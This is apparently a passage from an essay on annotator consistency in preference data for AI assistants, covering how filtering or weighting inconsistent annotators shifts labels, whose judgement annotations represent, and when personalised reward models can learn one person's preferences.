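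Those filters flag people who differ from others. A consistency test compares an annotator's answers with each other, so it should be fairer to minorities, unless the tester takes the order of the items from the majority. In that case, an annotator who ranks the risks differently will fail because her opinion is unusual, even if her answers are consistent.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators can also shift the result when consistency is related to the value being measured. In the PluriHarms data, annotators with higher inconsistency ratios were more lenient, although the limits of the rating scale may explain part of that. If a consistency test fails 40% of the annotators who would help with a borderline request and 20% of those who would decline, removing everyone who fails shifts the remaining labels toward declining.

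| | Would help | Would decline | Share who would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| After removing those who fail | 33 | 36 | 48% |
| Weights of 0.6 (help) and 0.9 (decline) instead | 33 | 40.5 | 45% |

The majority has changed from helping to declining, although no annotator has changed their mind. Weighting affects each person less than filtering does, but in this case it shifts the total more.

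Whether 48% is better than 55% depends on why the 22 lenient annotators failed. Removing them corrects an error if they had no opinion and picked the helpful reply out of habit, but it discards a real view if they favour helping and express it erratically. Retesting them with the replies in the opposite order and with reverse-keyed items would help show which. If they still lean towards helping, the developer can restore the original balance by counting each remaining lenient annotator 1.67 times (55/33) and each remaining strict one 1.25 times (45/36), as pollsters do to adjust for groups that rarely answer.

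A project can also ask annotators for their reasons before removing them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks. In its main phase, it asked for a written justification of 28% of choices and looked for repeated poor answers, copied text and suspected use of AI. Ruth could pass such a check by explaining why a deadline matters to her. But people can invent good reasons for arbitrary choices, so justifications are more useful for detecting carelessness than for proving that someone holds a value.

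### Whose judgement is it?

Whether the developer should discard Ruth's labels also depends on why it wanted them. In Coyne's account, annotators may extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence, or have some authority of their own.

When annotators extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. Coyne puts OpenAI's InstructGPT project in this category, because it tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. An annotator's incoherence matters only indirectly in this role. Ines is coherent, but the designers should discard her labels if they want the assistant to turn the patient away. They should keep Ruth's labels if they would treat all four users as she does.

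When annotators judge a fact, such as whether a stated dose is safe, contradictory answers can't all be true, so it makes sense to discount the labels of someone who often contradicts herself. When the labels are evidence of what a community thinks, annotators serve as a representative sample of that community. If a third of the public has no coherent position on autonomy, a sample that excludes such people isn't representative. The developer should still remove labels that come from random clicking, but should report "no opinion" as a finding.

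Discarding labels is hardest to justify when annotators have authority. Coyne compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature", whose judgements count because of who its members are, not because the judgements are correct. He argues that it makes little sense to treat people as stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing with each other or with the designers. The same reasoning seems to apply to annotators who disagree with themselves, since legislatures don't expel members for voting inconsistently.

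This authority has limits. Coyne says that a judgement about harm must still be a reasonable view of harm, and a random click isn't a judgement. The developer can replace someone who clicked at random with another person from the same part of the population, so that the group stays representative. For Ruth, it is better to show her the four answers side by side, ask whether she wants to change any, and accept the ones she keeps.

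Coyne thinks either the designers' judgement or the annotators' authority could be appropriate when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question. How far an assistant should help adults take risks looks like such a question. A developer that openly applies its own policy can therefore drop Ruth's labels, but one that claims to follow the public can't drop them just because her answers lack a pattern. Coyne calls it "misattribution" when a developer's public account of its process doesn't match what it does, and warns that this can make the developer look less responsible for harm than it is.

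### Learning one person's preferences

A personalised reward model predicts what a particular person would prefer, which requires that person's preferences to be stable enough to learn. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for this stability before personalising a model.

In both the steady and erratic groups from earlier, positions account for 30% of the variance in ratings. A model that estimates someone's position from eight items could explain about 23% of the variance in answers to a new item, and more items could never raise that above 30%. Asking people about the request itself could raise the limit to 75% in the steady group, because their item-specific views are lasting, but only to 35% in the erratic group.

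A personalised model for Ruth should therefore learn from her choices about similar requests instead of giving her a single weight on autonomy. When the assistant is for her own use, her lack of a general position is no reason to override her. If she wants help with fasting but not with climbing, the assistant can follow both wishes.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asks people what a robot should do in different scenes. It scores each participant's consistency on the same 20 scenarios and uses the score as a weight when combining people's answers. The weight doesn't change the predictions for any individual, so unusual people aren't penalized in their own models, though it can still reduce their influence on everyone else's.

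Leaving individual predictions unchanged is riskier when a person has no opinion, because the model will fit some pattern to a few dozen arbitrary choices and might then apply it to decisions she would have made differently. The developer can guard against this by running the held-out test described earlier separately for each value. Where the personal model predicts no better than the average model, the assistant can use the average model or ask her.
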